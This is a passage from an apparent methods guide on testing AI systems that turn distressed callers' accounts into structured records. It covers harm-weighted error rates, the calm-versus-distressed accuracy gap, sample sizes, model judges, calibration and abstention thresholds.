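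When a system refuses to process an account, testers should count an omission in every field that had something to find and give no credit for the blanks. Otherwise a system that refused the woman's call would still get two fields out of ten right. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) similarly gives zero to failed, empty or late runs, and *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), a test of public-sector records, replaces any output in the wrong format with an empty table. Testers should still report refusals separately, because changing a safety filter may fix them.

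### Weighting errors by harm

A wrong first name and a wrong flat number each count as one error in the rates above. Weights can reflect the difference in harm:

weighted error = sum of the weights of the wrong fields / sum of all the weights

If the weapon and the flat number each have a weight of 5 and the other eight fields each have a weight of 1, the weights add up to 18. The first system got the weapon, the flat number and the day wrong, so its weighted error is 11/18, or 61%. Without weights, its error would be 30%.

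*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) uses the same formula for bank statements and invoices, and proves that it can't be the only test. With the weights above, a system that always got the weapon wrong and everything else right would have a weighted error of 28%, slightly better than the 30% for a system that got every field wrong 30% of the time. Raising the weight for weapons would reverse that ranking, but for any set of weights, some other pair of systems has the same problem. Lonkar therefore sets a separate limit on each critical kind of error, and a system must meet all of them whatever its average.

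Some tests cap the score instead. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which scores simulated patients in mental-health interviews, limits the score to 2 out of 5 if there is one severe error. A cap stops a good average from hiding a serious error, but it doesn't show whether the error was in the address or the weapon. *ExtractBench Pro* has another useful measure, the share of documents with no errors. For emergency calls, the equivalent would be the share of records in which every critical field is right.

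Weights can also depend on the kind of error. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), a study of heart reports, treats inventing a measurement as worse than missing one. That is sensible for the flat number, because a blank prompts the call-taker to ask. This weighting isn't always right, because omissions can be much more common. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, doctors checked 450 notes that a language model had written from medical consultations. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 191 invented sentences, 44% were major, compared with 17% of 1,712 omissions, so omissions accounted for 286 major errors and inventions for 84.

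### Who should set the weights

Lonkar recommends that the people responsible for the work set the weights before anyone sees the results. The 61% figure shows why, because it depends on giving the highest weight to two fields that this system got wrong. The table gives a weight of 5 to other people's possible priorities and a weight of 1 to every other field.

| Who sets the weights | Fields with a weight of 5 | Weighted error |
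|---|---|---|
| The example above | Weapon, flat number | 11/18 = 61% |
| Call-taker | Weapon, flat number, street, where the attacker is now | 11/26 = 42% |
| Court | Day, weapon, injury | 11/22 = 50% |
| Clinician | Injury | 3/14 = 21% |

Every row scores the same system output with different weights. A call-taker has to send help to the right place and warn the officers. A court may care more about the day, because Daniel could have an alibi for Tuesday, and it needs to know that the woman contradicted herself about the knife. A clinician treating her ribs hardly needs the flat number. A supplier who chose the weights after the test could pick the ones that favoured its product.

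The person who sets the weights may not be the one who suffers from an error. A wrong date wastes a few minutes of an asylum caseworker's time, but it could make the applicant lose the claim. Former applicants and survivors' organizations should therefore have a say in the weights, and testers should publish them so that others can recalculate the result. In medicine, few researchers have studied harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

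Testers can plant errors to check whether the scoring follows the agreed priorities. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that reads documents, used 240 kinds of planted error and 90 harmless changes. The researchers then adjusted the scoring, aiming for a critical error, such as a reversed negation, to lower the score by at least ten points and a harmless change to leave it the same. They set the severity levels themselves, but a service should ask its own staff how serious each kind of error is.

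### The distress gap

Testers can use the calm accounts in the evaluation set to estimate how much of the difficulty comes from distress:

distress gap = score on calm accounts − score on matched distressed accounts

If a system gets the address right in 92% of calm accounts and 83% of matched distressed ones, the gap is nine percentage points, and its error rate more than doubles, from 8% to 17%. The gap should always appear beside the two scores, because a system that gets 60% right on both has no gap but is still too inaccurate to use.

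Suppose those figures come from 300 matched pairs. A paired comparison looks at what happened within each pair:

| | Distressed account right | Distressed account wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calm account right | 243 | 33 |
| Calm account wrong | 6 | 18 |

The gap is (33 − 6)/300, or 9 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why pairing makes the estimate more precise. Some accounts are hard for any system because the line is bad or the address is unusual, and comparing matched accounts removes much of that variation. The 95% interval is 9 points plus or minus 4.0 with pairing, compared with plus or minus 5.2 without it. Getting the same precision without pairing would take about 530 accounts of each kind.

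The benefit of pairing depends on how well the calls are matched. Calls from different people that are matched only on length and accent may have little else in common, while an actor's calm reading of a distressed caller's transcript is a much closer match for the original call. The same calculation applies when two systems process the same accounts, because their results are already paired.

### How many accounts a test needs

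For a simple error rate, such as the share of accounts with a wrong address, the number of accounts needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the margin on either side of it, and 1.96 gives a 95% interval. Estimating an error rate of 9% to within three points takes about 350 independent accounts. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 1,400.

Fields from the same account aren't independent. If the line is bad, the software may get the name, the street and the day wrong together. When each account has m fields and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same account, the effective number of fields is:

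effective number = total fields / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A test with 100 accounts of ten fields each has 1,000 fields. If errors in the same account have a correlation of 0.2, those fields provide as much information as 1,000/2.8, or about 357, independent ones. The margin around a 9% error rate is then about three points, while a naive calculation that treats the fields as independent gives 1.8. Miller found a larger effect in a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the correct margin was about three times the naive one. Collecting more accounts therefore narrows the margin more than adding fields to the form.

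A perfect result leaves some uncertainty about the true error rate. If a system makes no errors in n independent accounts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1% for 300 accounts. Lonkar calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 2,995 cases without an error. A service that sets limits on several fields needs more accounts, because each limit is another chance for a bad system to pass by luck. With ten critical fields, a cautious correction raises the 300 accounts to about 530.

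These numbers count only accounts where the error is possible. A test of false resolution needs 300 contradictions, and if one call in 100 contains one, a random sample would need 30,000 calls. It is more practical to collect contradictory accounts on purpose and then adjust for how rare they are in the service's own calls.

### Comparing systems with people

A service also needs to know how well its staff do the same job. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and software the same material, recruiting enough people from outside the research team, and reporting how much their results vary. Few researchers provide such detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 tests for models that interpret images and found that 49 reported human performance, but only one stated a time limit.

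Timing matters particularly when scoring emergency calls. The woman mentions the knife 40 seconds in, then says at five minutes that she didn't see one. A call-taker who has to warn officers after one minute would rightly record a knife. Software that processes the finished recording has both statements to work from, so comparing its record with the call-taker's would be unfair. A better test stops the recording at the same points for both, such as one minute, three minutes and the end, and scores each record against what the caller had said by then.

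The software and the people it is compared with should also work from the same input. If the software receives the audio, people should hear it too, rather than read a faulty transcript as the hotline operators did in Deng and colleagues' study. This comparison measures only the listening and recording parts of a call-taker's job, since call-takers can normally ask questions as well. The people in the comparison shouldn't be those who wrote the reference record, because that gave Laato and colleagues' annotators a slight advantage.

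*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends publishing each person's answers, because an average hides the gap between the best and the worst. A system that beats the average call-taker overall may still invent more addresses than any call-taker, so the comparison should cover each type of error.

### Models as judges

Software can check whether a building number or date exactly matches the reference. Descriptions are harder to score, because "sore ribs" and "hurts to breathe" may or may not count as the same injury. Testers increasingly ask another language model to decide. Ferguson and colleagues' *ExtractBench* gives each field its own scoring rule, with exact matching for identifiers and a model's judgement for free text. This avoids using a model's judgement, the least reliable method, for fields where a single wrong character matters.

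Evidence suggests that model judges do well when they compare a short fact with a known answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a model judge was right about 92% of facts in short answers and 94% in long ones. Model judges do worse on open-ended work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's marks for answers to a Polish legal exam differed substantially from human examiners' marks. Most fields in a record are more like short facts than legal arguments.

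Even a fairly accurate judge distorts a score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity).

judged accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Two systems with true accuracies of 95% and 85% would appear to score 87% and 81%, so four points of the difference between them disappear. Solving the equation for true accuracy corrects this:

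true accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction needs a sample that people have also marked, to measure the judge's errors. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 marked answers were enough to narrow the corrected score to a ten-point range.

To measure the distress gap, testers should estimate the judge's errors separately on calm and distressed accounts. Suppose a system is 90% accurate on both, but the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers about calm accounts and only 85% about distressed ones, perhaps because the wording is less tidy. If the judge's specificity is 70% on both, the uncorrected scores would be 88.5% and 79.5%, a nine-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

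The choice of judge adds uncertainty too. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions made the usual error margins 53–70% too small in two applications. Adding more test cases doesn't solve this. Testers can use several judges and several versions of the instructions, and they can let a judge abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method in which an uncertain judge passes the case to a person, with a statistical limit on the error rate among the cases it keeps. People should check the weapon, the address and other critical descriptions whether or not the judge abstains.

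### Confidence and abstention

Many systems can attach a confidence to each value, and a call-taker might reasonably check only the doubtful ones. That works if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the values with a confidence of 90% are right. Testers can measure this with the Brier score, which is (confidence − outcome)² for each value, where the outcome is 1 if the value is right and 0 if it is wrong. They average the score over all values, and lower is better. An invented "flat 4" scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.25 at 50%.

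Models are often overconfident. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but their error rates ranged from 3% when extracting fields from text to 80% on a set of factual questions. None of the tasks involved distressed speakers.

The confidence a model states in words contains some information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16 to 27 percentage points in four models, compared with 3 to 11 for recalibrated confidence. But stated confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer. Testers can therefore measure how often values marked "95% sure" are right in a separate set of accounts, and use that figure instead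 of 95%.

Abstention, where a system leaves a field for a person to complete, needs two numbers. One is the share of fields the system completes, and the other is the error rate among those. Either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Kotte gives the smallest share of cases that a system must pass on to reach a target:

minimum share = (error rate − target) / (1 − target)

If a system gets the address wrong in 15% of distressed calls and the service accepts errors in 5% of the addresses it receives, the system must withhold its answer on at least 10.5% of calls. That minimum assumes it withholds only wrong addresses, so the real share will be higher. Kotte also set confidence thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, where the models' error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A threshold that works on calm accounts may also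 fail on distressed ones, so testers should set it using distressed accounts and then check it on other distressed accounts.

The right threshold differs between fields, because checking takes time and some errors do more harm. Under a rule that Lonkar derives, a person should check a value when:

probability it is right < 1 − probability it is still wrong after review − cost of checking / cost of an error

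Suppose a value still has a 5% chance of being wrong after a reviewer has checked it. If a wrong flat number is 50 times as bad as having to check it, someone should check any flat number with less than a 93% chance of being right. If a wrong first name is only five times as bad as having to check it, the threshold falls to 75%. During a live call, the check can be as simple as asking the caller which flat she is in.
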